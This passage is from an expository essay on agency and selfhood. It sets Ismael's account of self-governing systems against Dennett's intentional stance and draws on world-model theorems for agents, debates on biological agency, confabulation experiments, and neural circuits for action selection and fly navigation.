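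Their method amounts to offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a gate opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it. An experimenter asks the agent either to press a left-hand button and then get the gate to open at most k times in ten attempts, or to press a right-hand button and then get it to open more than k times. When k is six, a perfect agent presses the right-hand button, because more than six openings has a 65% chance. When k is seven, it presses the left-hand button, because at most seven openings has a 62% chance. From this switch at seven, the experimenter can infer that the gate opens about 70% of the time, without having watched the agent push it.

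By asking similar questions about every action in every state, the experimenter can reconstruct how the whole environment works. If P is the true probability of some result, the error in the estimate is no more than:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.24 when goals have up to 11 steps, 0.07 when they have up to 101, and 0.02 when they have up to 1,001. An agent that can pursue goals with more steps must therefore contain a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its first action need not contain a model.

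The researchers tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment accurately when the agents did well on average.

Two of the assumptions are unnecessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. For random choices, the proof requires δ to be less than one half. The bets about the gate show why some limit is necessary. An agent that tossed a coin would always have a 50% chance of success, which is at least half the best possible chance, but we could learn nothing about the gate from its choices. Cifuentes also proves that we can work out an agent's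 model even if the agent is good at far fewer goals.

#### A model without a chart

These results support part of Ismael's view, her claim that complex long-term plans require a model. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have one. Their proof counts against the idea, which they attribute to Rodney Brooks, that a robot can produce all intelligent behaviour without learning an internal model because the world is its own best model.

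But a model in this sense need not be a hub. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy, its complete mapping from situations and goals to actions, contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. They say this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. For example, a crew could carry a rule book with a separate order for every position and goal. If the orders were good enough, someone could work out the chart from them, but no page would be a chart and the crew would never have to combine anything.

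The rule book is less flexible than a chart, but the theorem treats them the same because it assumes that the environment never changes. An earlier result by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that agents that adapt to a wide range of changes in their environment must have learned a causal model. It still doesn't show where the model is or how the agent consults it.

The theorems also leave out how agents form goals. In all of Richens and colleagues' examples, the goal comes from outside the agent, and in Virgo and colleagues' work an observer specifies it.

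### Two ways to separate agency from self-organisation

Horibe and Suzuki try to explain where goals come from. They distinguish between structural self-organisation, in which patterns form under external constraints, and teleological self-organisation, in which a system generates the constraints that guide it.

Their explanation has two parts. In internal coarse-graining, a system compresses the detailed state of its parts into a few large-scale variables, without anyone outside choosing which details to ignore. In downward causation, those variables then limit what the parts do. Horibe and Suzuki don't mean that a new physical force acts on the parts, only that the organisation of the whole restricts their possibilities. They compare several systems:

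| System | Compresses its own state? | Does the large scale constrain the parts? | Horibe and Suzuki's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | No | No agency |
| Neural network that learns to compress images | Yes | No | No agency |
| Watt governor, whose spinning arms regulate a steam engine | No | Yes | No agency |
| Deep-learning system that plans with a learned model | Yes | Yes | Structural only, because designers set its objective |
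| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Minimal agency |
| Human being | Yes | Yes | Greatest agency |

The first two tests don't distinguish agents from all other self-organising systems. Horibe and Suzuki use Haken's slaving principle as an example of internal coarse-graining, and the light in a laser also constrains the atoms that produce it. A laser therefore seems to pass both tests, so whether it counts as an agent depends on whether it makes its own constraints. That criterion is close to the organisational account's concern with need, and it doesn't require a hub either, because an order parameter isn't a hub.

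Horibe and Suzuki add that an agent can make errors. The state it anticipates can differ from the state it reaches, and the difference prompts a correction. They give the example of *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises. In its usual surroundings, a rise in temperature comes before a fall in oxygen. When experimenters reversed this relation, the bacteria evolved a weaker response, which shows that the anticipation is not a fixed consequence of physics. But a population that changes over generations is adaptive in Ismael's sense, and the result doesn't show that any single bacterium revised its expectations.

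López-Díaz and Gershenson agree that anticipation matters, but they separate four conditions that writers on agency often combine:

- **Autonomy:** the system rebuilds the constraints that keep it going, while matter and energy pass through it.
- **Goal-directedness:** its activity favours conditions in which it can survive.
- **Agency:** it anticipates possible futures and changes how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly.
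- **Open-endedness:** it can remake its ways of sensing and acting, and even the standards that define its survival.

They start from cells, whose parts wear out at different rates and need continual replacement. They argue that a cell's organisation already has a primitive form of anticipation, because the cell has to rebuild each part in time for other processes that depend on it. They don't treat the four conditions as successive stages of evolution, and a system can have goals without being an agent.

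This separation is useful because it avoids using one word for both a cell's tendency to maintain itself and its use of expectations to decide what to do. Ismael requires an explicit representation of goals, whereas López-Díaz and Gershenson require anticipation, which many chemical processes might provide through their timing, without pooling their information. López-Díaz and Gershenson offer provisional signs that experimenters could use to recognise each condition. The value of their theory will depend on whether those signs give clear results in real cells.

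### Does biology need the concept of agency?

DiFrisco and Gawne think the search for a general kind of biological agency is a mistake, and they call such agency "a concept without a research program". They argue that natural selection already explains why bacteria find food and why plants respond to their surroundings. In such cases, goal-directedness is simply adaptation. Some animals with complex nervous systems also mentally represent goals, including arbitrary ones like winning a game. DiFrisco and Gawne see nothing else common to yeast, ferns and mammals that a theory of agency could explain.

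DiFrisco and Gawne ask defenders of agency to find goals that differ from those set by natural selection and that lead to different predictions. Apparent examples don't satisfy them. Some insects lay their eggs on glass or car bonnets, apparently mistaking the surface for water, but past selection explains the behaviour, which goes wrong because the environment has changed. Males of the small marsupial genus *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they die soon afterwards. This looks self-destructive, but DiFrisco and Gawne say the only way to find out whether it is adaptive is to see whether these males leave more offspring.

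They also reject the argument that agency must come in degrees because it evolved gradually. Flight in birds evolved gradually too, but saying that their wingless ancestors could fly a little would explain nothing.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball agrees that some defenders of agency have made excessive claims, such as that mechanisms can't explain it. He defends the more modest view that agency is real and arises from mechanisms and evolution. Saying that ice melts is compatible with explaining the change through hydrogen bonds, and he thinks the word "agency" can be useful in the same way.

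Ball also argues that natural selection leaves too much unexplained. It explains why foxes chase hares, but not whether a particular fox gives up or which way the hare turns. A hungry fox may stay with its young instead of hunting, and calling this adaptive afterwards wouldn't have helped anyone predict it. Ball wants a theory of how organisms prioritise goals and resolve conflicts between them.

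He makes a good case that adaptation and mechanism answer different questions. He doesn't quite show that a single theory will cover foxes, bacteria and the viruses that infect them, since the mechanisms may have little in common. Bourrat and Barron (2026) take a more practical position in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, saying that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and easier to compute with than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but risk leaving things out. DiFrisco, who remains unconvinced, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is life just different* (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all life risks implying a hidden self-awareness.

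Ismael's self-governing systems are hard to place in this dispute, because a system can represent a goal without having a human kind of mind. DiFrisco and Gawne say that investigators can establish goals unrelated to evolutionary fitness only in human beings, who can report what they are thinking. They also say that a goal explains nothing unless it corresponds to something detectable besides the behaviour's outcome. The experiment with desert ants on stilts suggests that investigators can detect something of this kind without a verbal report. Natural selection still favours getting home, so the ants aren't the exception that DiFrisco and Gawne ask for. But the experimenters couldn't have predicted from natural selection alone where an ant on stilts would start looking for its nest.

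## Are goals and a self really there, or only useful fictions?

Dennett and Ismael agree that people, termite colonies and chess programs all consist of parts that have no goals, and that we can still often predict all three by attributing goals to them. They disagree about what makes these attributions true. Dennett requires only that the attributions capture a pattern in the system's behaviour. Ismael also requires a process inside the system that works roughly as the attributions describe.

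### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for prediction, or "stances". From the physical stance, we would predict a chess computer's next move by working out what every electrical charge in its circuits will do. Ismael notes that such predictions are very precise but take a long time and require detailed knowledge. From the design stance, we assume that the machine works as its designers intended. We can then predict, without knowing anything about circuits, that a certain button will start a new game, but we will be wrong if the button has come loose. From the intentional stance, we treat the computer as an agent that knows the rules and wants to win, so we expect it to capture an undefended queen. This prediction takes a second or two, but it fails if the program plays badly.

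Any system that we can usefully predict in this third way counts as intentional. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes Dennett's claim that some computers "undeniably are intentional systems", whether or not they are conscious or have thoughts.

If a system has beliefs and desires whenever we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does, too many things seem to qualify. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to be there. According to *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, Dennett answered that a system has beliefs and desires only if we need the intentional stance to predict it reliably and in detail, and physics predicts a lectern at least as well. But a Martian scientist with enough computing power might predict people from physics too. Whether we have beliefs would then seem to depend on how well the observer can predict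 us without assuming them.

### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offered a more objective standard. He printed rectangles of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, so the rectangle showed five black bars. He then added different amounts of random error to the printing.

A list of every dot's colour takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Someone who notices the bars can describe them once and then list the exceptions. Dennett gives no formula for the length of that list, but information theory does. If p is the share of dots that have the wrong colour, the most efficient list takes about:

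900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

For someone who knows about the bars, describing the dots takes 73 bits when 1% of them are wrong and 730 bits when 25% are wrong. When half are wrong, the description takes 900 bits, as long as the full list, so knowing about the bars saves nothing. Dennett says that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. A Martian who recorded every dot but never noticed the bars would therefore have missed something real.

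His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. This rule is enough to predict everything on the grid. Yet some arrangements travel across it, and a vast arrangement of cells could work as a general-purpose computer and therefore play chess. One estimate is that such a machine, which could also copy itself, would need about ten trillion cells. Someone who recognised that it was playing chess could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do, instead of tracking all those cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

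Dennett also holds that beliefs have effects. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York would come to believe that lunch was free. Changing the sign's meaning would alter the crowd more than changing its colour. Dennett counts finding this out as discovering a cause. "Useful fiction" is therefore a poor summary of his view of beliefs, which he calls mild realism.

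Dennett's realism about beliefs is mild partly because he thinks two different patterns can fit the same person. He imagines that Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behaviour much better than chance, but they make different mistakes. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones can treat his own mistake as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what Ella would order for dinner. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has identified her real beliefs.

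This is hard to accept about such a grave decision. Dennett grants that a close look at the moments before Ella acted would favour Brown, but says that anyone looking that closely would have left the intentional stance for a lower one. Ismael would presumably disagree, because she thinks that when we say somebody is weighing a decision, we are already describing a process inside them.

### One pattern from two processes

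Dennett also produced the bars in a second way. He started with a rectangle where black dots clustered around five positions and gradually thinned out between them. He then repeatedly placed a narrow window, three dots high, at random and gave every dot inside it the majority colour. Fairly sharp edges appeared between black and white, although no instruction specified an edge.

Dennett uses this example against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who holds that beliefs are real only if they match sentence-like structures in the brain. Dennett thinks our beliefs may look so definite because we express them in separate words, even if nothing equally definite lies behind them. A rule of good reasoning might shape what people do without being written anywhere in the brain, just as the principles of aerodynamics shape a bird's wing.

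The voting dots, a small self-organising system, show that a pattern can be orderly even when the process that produces it is not. So the rationality of human behaviour doesn't prove that anyone reasons. But the dots don't show that human reasoning works this way, and Dennett says only that Fodor's view goes beyond the evidence, not that it is false.

Ismael requires only a process that represents goals and works out how to reach them. Unlike Fodor, she doesn't require that process to use sentences. She also doesn't expect anyone to see deliberation by looking at single neurons, since a government or an army also consists of "stupid particles" at the finest level of description.

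We can test Ismael's claim on the previous section's crew with a rule book. As long as nothing changes, the intentional stance predicts their ship just as well as it predicts a ship whose crew have a chart, but her claim implies that only the crew with the chart literally work out how to reach the harbour. The two crews start to behave differently when, for example, a new sandbank forms and the crew with the rule book have to rewrite many separate orders.

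Dennett could welcome this result and say that the ship with the chart shows a richer pattern, which the intentional stance captures better, while still denying that literal goals begin at any particular point. A rule book with an index of hazards would fall between a plain rule book and a full chart, and so would a chart that covered only the last ten miles. Ismael can accept such cases, since she says central models control more in some systems than in others, but then "threshold" is too strong a word for what she has found.

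Two other arguments make it harder to tie literal goals to a hub. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes that intentional concepts are legitimate only when they meet a "unity condition". Roughly, they must bring together episodes that a deeper explanation would treat separately, as when we predict that a dog will go after a rabbit by some means or other. This condition would exclude a thermostat, because a single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, but it wouldn't require a central model. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) argues that we have too little reason to think everyday psychology treats beliefs as internal states that cause actions. If so, Ismael can't simply assume that our ordinary talk of goals has always been about internal processes.

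### Does a chess program want to win?

Even if we find the process Ismael describes, we may not know what its states mean. Suppose somebody gives a guided missile the coordinates of an enemy command post, and the enemy moves the post to another town the day before the attack. The missile hits the empty building. Nothing inside the missile determines whether its goal was to reach the coordinates or to hit the command post. The stored numbers have a definite function, because changing them would change the missile's course. But to say what they stand for, we have to consider what the people who launched it were trying to hit.

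Dennett makes a related point that two people can agree on everything a device will do but disagree about when it makes errors. If a calculator prints 12 for 7 + 6, we can say that it is adding badly or that it is correctly computing some other function. He thinks there may be no answer to which it is really doing. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on the length of the shortest program that could translate a system's physical states into the proposed pattern. To read a chess game into passing clouds, the program would have to contain nearly all of the game itself. This test would rule out such contrived interpretations, but two rival interpretations might still be equally simple.

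A system that really deliberates can also have "beliefs" that exist only as patterns. In his 1978 collection *Brainstorms*, Dennett recalled a programmer who said of a rival's chess program that it thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and useful to an opponent, but nothing in the program represented that rule. The program explicitly represented positions and compared moves, and its tendency to move the queen early was a by-product. We can therefore describe part of what the program does literally and another part only as a pattern, so the distinction Ismael wants to draw between systems may also apply within a single system.

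Ismael complains that Dennett switches between chess programs and termite colonies to suit his argument. He uses the chess program as a plausible model of human thinking, then uses the termites to argue that deliberation is mere appearance. She is right that the two are different. A chess program that compares possible moves by how likely they are to lead to checkmate has an explicit goal and works out how to achieve it. A missile with an adjustable target has at least an explicit goal. Both literally have goals in this limited sense, but it doesn't follow that either wants anything or that its goal matters to it.

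Ismael calls self-governance "at best a precursor" to human intentionality, which also involves language, culture and social life. Her conclusion is less cautious, saying that self-governance supports "the literal applicability of intentional description". It would be more accurate to say that words like "goal" and "plan" apply literally to self-governing systems, whereas "believe" and "intend" may require more than self-governance.

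### The theatre and the narrator

Dennett thinks most people assume, without noticing, that there is a place in the brain where everything they see and hear comes together for an inner self, which watches it and gives orders to the body. He calls this place the Cartesian Theater, after René Descartes, who held that the self is a simple, non-physical thing. Dennett's doubts about the self begin with this picture, which explains very little because the inner self would need its own way of seeing and deciding.

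In a passage that Ismael quotes, Dennett compares looking for a self in the brain to looking for a train on his first visit to London. He followed a sign to the "Subway" and came out on the other side of the road. Similarly, he says, someone who enters the brain through the eye and follows the nerves will come out at a muscle without having found a self.

He replaces the theatre with the Joycean Machine, named after the novelist James Joyce. It consists of processes spread through the brain that select from the information available and compose a running story about what "I" see, think and do. They revise the story and fill its gaps as they go. Ismael accepts nearly all of this, but she rejects the further claim that the story has no influence on what the body does. On that view, she says, taking the story to be the source of behaviour is like thinking an engine runs on its own smoke.

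She sets out three possible architectures:

| Architecture | Where sensory information goes | What controls the body |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organising system | Straight to separate motor systems | Many separate links between sensing and moving |
| Navigating system | Onto a central map, which deliberation uses | The results of deliberation, at least some of the time |
| Narrator without control | Onto a central map, which deliberation uses | Other subsystems, while deliberation produces only talk |

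Ismael thinks Dennett is describing the third architecture when he compares the mind to a termite colony, and she calls it an uncomfortable position between the other two. A Joycean Machine uses a lot of resources, and systems that do so don't ordinarily evolve unless they bring some benefit. Dennett himself often stresses this point, so he should expect the narrator to help with steering.

Her notes also contain evidence that he did expect this. In one passage she quotes, he says that representing things to ourselves lets us be "self-governors or executives in ways no other creature approaches". In another, he gives the Joycean Machine the job of settling disputes between subsystems. Even if Dennett didn't hold the third architecture consistently, it is still worth testing, because the psychologist Daniel Wegner and others have argued that the feeling of consciously willing an action is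 often an interpretation the mind adds to the action.

### Could a narrator be useful without steering?

The argument from cost has a gap, because a narrator might be worth having for its effects on other people, even if it doesn't control what we do. In 2011 the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that human reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to assess other people's arguments. A person who can explain an awkward action may keep friends and allies, even if the explanation had nothing to do with the action. Ismael comes close to this idea in a footnote, where she compares our records of our own thinking with companies' reports to shareholders. Such records may have purposes that don't require much accuracy.

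Some social uses do seem to require control, however. If I promise to meet you at noon and the promise has no effect on what I do, you will soon stop believing my promises. A defender of the idle narrator could reply that the narrator only has to predict what the body will do, just as a weather forecast is useful without controlling the weather. But people make promises partly because others can't rely on their inclinations. If someone gets out of a warm bed because they promised to the day before, a forecast based on their inclinations would have wrongly predicted that they would stay there.

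In 2011, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested whether explicit plans affect what people do. They sent more than 3,000 employees of a company letters listing the times of free flu vaccinations at work. Some letters also prompted people to write down the date and time they planned to go. About 33% of the employees who received no prompt got vaccinated, compared with about 37% of those who did. The effect is small, and the prompt may have worked partly by making the appointment easier to remember. But Ismael thinks that remembering a plan and acting on it is one of the things the narrative is for.

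### When people misdescribe their own choices

The best evidence for the idea that the self is an idle narrator comes from confabulation, in which people give false explanations that they believe are true. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a teenager known as P.S., whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They briefly showed him a picture of a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. The claw reached only his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and the snowy scene reached only his right.

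The researchers then asked him to choose related pictures from a set in front of him. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had seen the left hand's choice but not the snow, and it immediately produced an explanation. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of behaviour it didn't necessarily cause.

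For that one action, P.S. seems to have had Ismael's third architecture. But he is one patient, and his brain had lost its normal way of passing the missing information between its halves. Later work also complicates the broader claim that such surgery creates two separate minds. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two other patients could say whether an object had appeared, and roughly where, on either side of their vision. The patients could respond with either hand, but they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. Other researchers replied that the patients might have used remaining connections or picked up cues from their own movements.

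Healthy people make similar mistakes. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the rightmost pair and only 12% chose the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when asked. Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that position may not have been anybody's reason. If shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the others, they were right to say they had chosen by quality.

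Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the outcome of a choice. In their 2005 study, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed the switch straight away in only about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even including suspicions they reported later. Some defended their choice by mentioning features that only the rejected photograph had, such as earrings. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

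People notice the switch more often when they think back carefully. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2013, but for some of the choices a trained interviewer first helped people recall, step by step, how they had decided. With this help, they detected the switch 80% of the time. People may therefore have access to more of their reasons than they normally use when answering a casual question.

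Choice blindness is also limited evidence about control. The experimenter swaps the photograph after the participant has chosen a face, so the result doesn't show that the original choice bypassed deliberation. Somebody could choose a face for a good reason, forget the reason and then invent another. The experiment shows that people are poor at reporting their own past reasons, but it doesn't test whether their present reasons affect what they do next.

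On this second question, choice blindness gives some support to Ismael. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people for their views on political issues and secretly reversed some of the answers. The participants corrected only about half of the changes. When asked about the same issues again, including a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for the false answers. The stories people told about themselves had affected what they later said they believed, although the study measured questionnaire ratings rather than actions like leaving a job.

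Ismael distinguishes reporting a state of mind from declaring one. When a jury announces its verdict, the announcement makes it the jury's decision rather than describing a decision that already existed. "I'll take the job" works the same way, and confabulation doesn't make it false. But "I took the job because of the salary" is a claim about causes and can easily be wrong. The evidence of confabulation therefore casts more doubt on people's explanations than on their decisions.

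In 2006, Ismael said that the narrative is a "perfectly veridical portrait" apart from the usual mistakes of fact, and that its psychological part describes the stream of thought itself. Someone who praises the earrings in a photograph they rejected has misdescribed that stream, which counts against her claim. By 2014, she allowed that our lives may contain less self-government than we had thought, and more self-organisation that we rationalise afterwards. She added that an activity can still be ours if we could bring it under deliberate control, even when we don't.

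### A fiction like the Equator

Dennett's account of the self is less dismissive than the phrase "useful fiction" suggests. Dennett, in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, compares it to an object's centre of gravity. For two weights m₁ and m₂ at positions x₁ and x₂ along a light rod, the centre of gravity is at:

(m₁x₁ + m₂x₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Dennett thinks the self is the same kind of thing as a centre of gravity, which he calls a "theorist's fiction" with a well-defined role. If weights of 1 kg and 3 kg are fixed to the ends of a light, metre-long rod, their centre of gravity is 75 cm from the lighter one. Cutting the rod open there would reveal nothing special, but the rod will balance on a finger at that point. Similarly, he thinks the self is the point around which the stories about a person revolve.

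In *Artifactual selves*, Dennett (2016) defended this view against the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. He said she had overlooked the difference between a theorist's fiction and an illusion. The Equator isn't an illusion, although no sailor will see a line on the water. He also compared selves to dollars, poems and software, which aren't made of any particular material but need something material to carry them. He said we create selves when we try to make sense of complicated activity by supposing it has a single central source.

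This was a reply to Baker, not Ismael, but it helps show where Dennett and Ismael still disagree. The centre of gravity is a poor model for Ismael's hub, because you can move a lorry's centre of gravity only by moving the lorry or its load, whereas you can change where a ship goes just by moving a mark on its chart. Software is a much better comparison, because a program can control a machine without being an extra piece of hardware. Ismael herself suggests seeing the mind as a virtual machine that runs on the brain. If Dennett's selves resemble software, he and Ismael agree that no separate thing sits inside the head. They still disagree about the central source, since he says we suppose there is one, while she thinks the brain sometimes provides one.

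### Who occupies the point of view?

A central source of commands need not be a self. A ship's chart combines information and guides the ship, but we don't usually think the chart has a point of view. In *What Am I?*, the first chapter of her 2016 book, Ismael tries to explain how a subject could arise without assuming a soul in addition to the brain.

A table looks different from the front and from the side. To recognise it as the same table, the brain has to separate information about the table from information about the viewer's own position, as a ship's crew do with their surroundings. As the brain does this for sight, touch, hearing and movement, it forms a conception of a world and, at the same time, of someone who perceives it. In the chapter, Ismael says that the self is "nothing more than the formal subject" of this internal point of view.

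In her chapter, Ismael uses this idea to interpret one of Dennett's best-known stories, "Where Am I?", in which scientists connect his brain by radio to a distant body. When the body is lost, he seems to move in an instant. He later acquires a new body and a computer copy of his brain, and can't say which of these things he is. Ismael argues that the point of view has shifted, much as a film cuts from one camera to another, and that no mysterious object has jumped from place to place.

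Deng and Landsman object that a point of view normally belongs to somebody, and that whoever has it is distinct from it. Ismael may have explained how the brain constructs a point of view, but she hasn't explained how anyone comes to occupy it. They also ask who does the constructing.

Ismael bases her answer on Immanuel Kant. When I think that the noise I hear comes from the dog I see, the "I" marks that both experiences belong to one standpoint and that I have to make my thoughts consistent with each other. It doesn't refer to a further object that holds the experiences together. Combining the experiences produces their unity, and nobody has to be there beforehand to combine them. On her account, subpersonal processes in the brain construct a point of view, and she says "you get the occupant for free" once it exists.

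This explains well where the unity comes from, but it is less convincing about the occupant. If every point of view has an occupant, then so does a missile that represents its surroundings from where it is, and the word means very little. If only some points of view have occupants, Ismael has to say what else they need. She mentions combining several senses and ascribing thoughts to oneself, but these requirements describe a more complicated point of view, and someone who shares Deng and Landsman's doubts can still ask whether it has an occupant.

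Rea develops the objection in *The Metaphysics of the Narrative Self*. Ismael says in her book that the subject is something that "acts grammatically" as the bearer of a point of view, and also that it appears to itself in consciousness. Rea doesn't see how both can be true, since only something that can have experiences can notice how it appears. He also doesn't think she can treat the self as a fictional character, because if Bilbo Baggins exists at all, he is presumably some kind of abstract object, which is more than a grammatical subject.

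Rea prefers to separate the person, who has experiences and acts, from the self. Selves are more like characters in the stories people tell about themselves and each other, which is why somebody can have a past self, a public self and several possible selves. This removes the puzzle of how a character could notice anything, because the person does the noticing.

Ismael could adopt much of this without giving up her account of control. She already allows that the agent might be the whole brain and body, unified by a point of view, rather than the point of view alone. The occupant would then be a living human being, who was there before the narrative began. She would have to give up the claim that constructing a point of view brings its subject into existence, but she could still say that it turns an organism with many separate responses into one that can make a plan and carry it out.

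## Is there a hub in an animal's nervous system?

Ismael holds that a central subsystem in the head guides the human body, but she makes no claim about how the brain's low-level activity supports this subsystem. Deng and Landsman complain that her 2016 book doesn't discuss cognitive neuroscience, although her talks and other writings show that she knows the field. Neuroscientists have found a circuit in the fruit fly that performs some of the functions of a ship's map. The evidence from mice and octopuses is harder to interpret.

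### What a neural hub would look like

The ship suggests what a hub in a nervous system would have to do:

1. It would combine signals from several senses, so that an animal could learn something through one sense and act on it using another.
2. It would hold some information in a form that stays the same when the animal moves or turns, separately from information about where the animal is and which way it is facing.
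3. It would influence many muscles at once and change what they do together.
4. If an experimenter altered its contents, the animal's behaviour would change to match, as a ship changes course when somebody moves the mark on its chart.

The fourth condition matters most, because a brain could meet the first two by keeping a record that never affects what the animal does. The third isn't enough by itself either. A sudden bang makes a person's whole body flinch, but the flinch doesn't depend on stored information about the surroundings.

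Because Ismael allows a hub to be spread out, her claim might be impossible to test. Whatever researchers found in one part of a brain, a defender could say that the hub was spread across the rest. To make the claim testable, we need to know what would count against a hub. One example would be finding that an animal's limbs rely on separate estimates of the same thing, so that shifting one estimate misdirects only the limb that relies on it. Another would be finding that what an animal learns through one sense or limb never becomes available to the others. A third would be finding that each limb has to relearn its part whenever the goal changes.

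None of these findings would be decisive if it concerned only a single movement, because Ismael accepts that sensorimotor subsystems control some basic movements by themselves. We therefore have to ask about a particular kind of behaviour. For example, we can test whether a fly has a hub for its walking direction, but we can't test the general claim that it has a hub somewhere.

### Why central selection saves wiring

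Even an animal without a map has to settle conflicts between possible actions, because it can't use the same legs to approach food and run from a predator at once. *The basal ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) compares two ways of doing this.

In a distributed arrangement, every action inhibits every other. The action with the most support suppresses its rivals, which weakens their inhibition of it, so a small lead grows until one action wins. No single part of the network makes the selection. With n actions, each needs a link to the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) links.

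In a central arrangement, each action has one link to a selector and one link back. The link to the selector carries a signal of how strongly the current situation supports that action. With n actions, this takes 2n links.

| Competing actions | Links for mutual inhibition | Links for a central selector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 11 | 110 | 22 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 |

Adding an eleventh action takes 20 new links in the distributed network but only two in the central one. The central selector saves no links when there are three actions or fewer, so the argument applies mainly to animals that can do many different things. Redgrave and colleagues add that a separate selector lets evolution modify one part without disturbing the rest. In a network where selection emerges from all the parts together, a change that improved chewing might also affect when the animal stops eating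 to drink.

Redgrave and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, evolved as a central selector. The output cells of the basal ganglia constantly inhibit areas that produce movement, and an action goes ahead when this inhibition lifts. A good selector also needs some persistence. Otherwise, an animal that was both hungry and thirsty might take one bite, become slightly more thirsty than hungry, take one sip and go back to the food. They suggest that positive feedback could prevent this by temporarily strengthening the selected action.

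The saving is a reason to expect central selectors in large brains, but it doesn't show that any brain has one. Redgrave and colleagues expect many subsystems to select in a distributed way, and mutual inhibition is common in nervous systems, including within the basal ganglia. They also think animals need selection at several levels. People can walk and chew gum at once, so different sets of muscles must have separate selectors, but something has to prevent bad combinations such as walking forwards while looking backwards.

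A central selector need not be a hub, because it has to compare the support for eating with the support for drinking but needn't represent where the food and water are. It seems closer to meeting Ismael's 2014 definition of self-government, which requires a system to weigh competing claims. But a selector that always picks the action with the most support is like a person ruled by their strongest appetite, which Ismael regards as ineffective government. The selector would come closer to governing if the support for each action depended on a shared model of the animal's situation, so that support for drinking fell when the nearest river was a day's walk away.

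### How a fruit fly holds its course

In 2024, two research groups published experiments on a circuit that does use information about an animal's situation. For *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues held fruit flies in place on a small ball floating on air. A screen around each fly showed a bright vertical bar. When the fly turned the ball, the bar moved around the screen, as the sun seems to move around someone who turns on the spot. In this setting a fly often picks an apparently arbitrary direction relative to the bar and keeps to it for hundreds of body lengths, as a dung beetle does with the sky.

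The circuit works in these steps:

1. A ring of heading cells, known as EPG cells, contains a bump of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. The bump's position corresponds to the direction the fly is facing in the outside world.
2. A second group, the FC2 cells, has its own bump, whose position corresponds to the direction the fly is trying to go.
3. Both groups connect to 24 comparison cells, called PFL3 cells. Half of these send their output to the left side of the brain and half to the right.
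4. The left and right comparison cells receive copies of the heading signal that are rotated in opposite directions. Each side becomes more active when its rotated heading matches the goal better.
5. Cells that control turning respond to the difference between the two sides. If the right side is more active, the fly turns right.

Mussells Pires and colleagues describe the activity of one comparison cell as:

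f(cos(H − H₀) + d cos(G − G₀))

H is the fly's heading, G is its goal direction, and H₀ and G₀ are the heading and goal that excite this cell most. The number d is the strength of the goal signal relative to the heading signal. The function f makes the cell respond disproportionately when both signals are strong.

The comparison works only if f is nonlinear. If the cells just added their two inputs, each side's total would be the same whatever the fly's heading, because the cells' preferred directions are spread around the whole circle. If f instead squared the summed inputs, a simpler curve than the one the researchers measured, the result would include the product of the heading and goal inputs. Each side's total would then vary with the cosine of the angle between its rotated heading and the goal.

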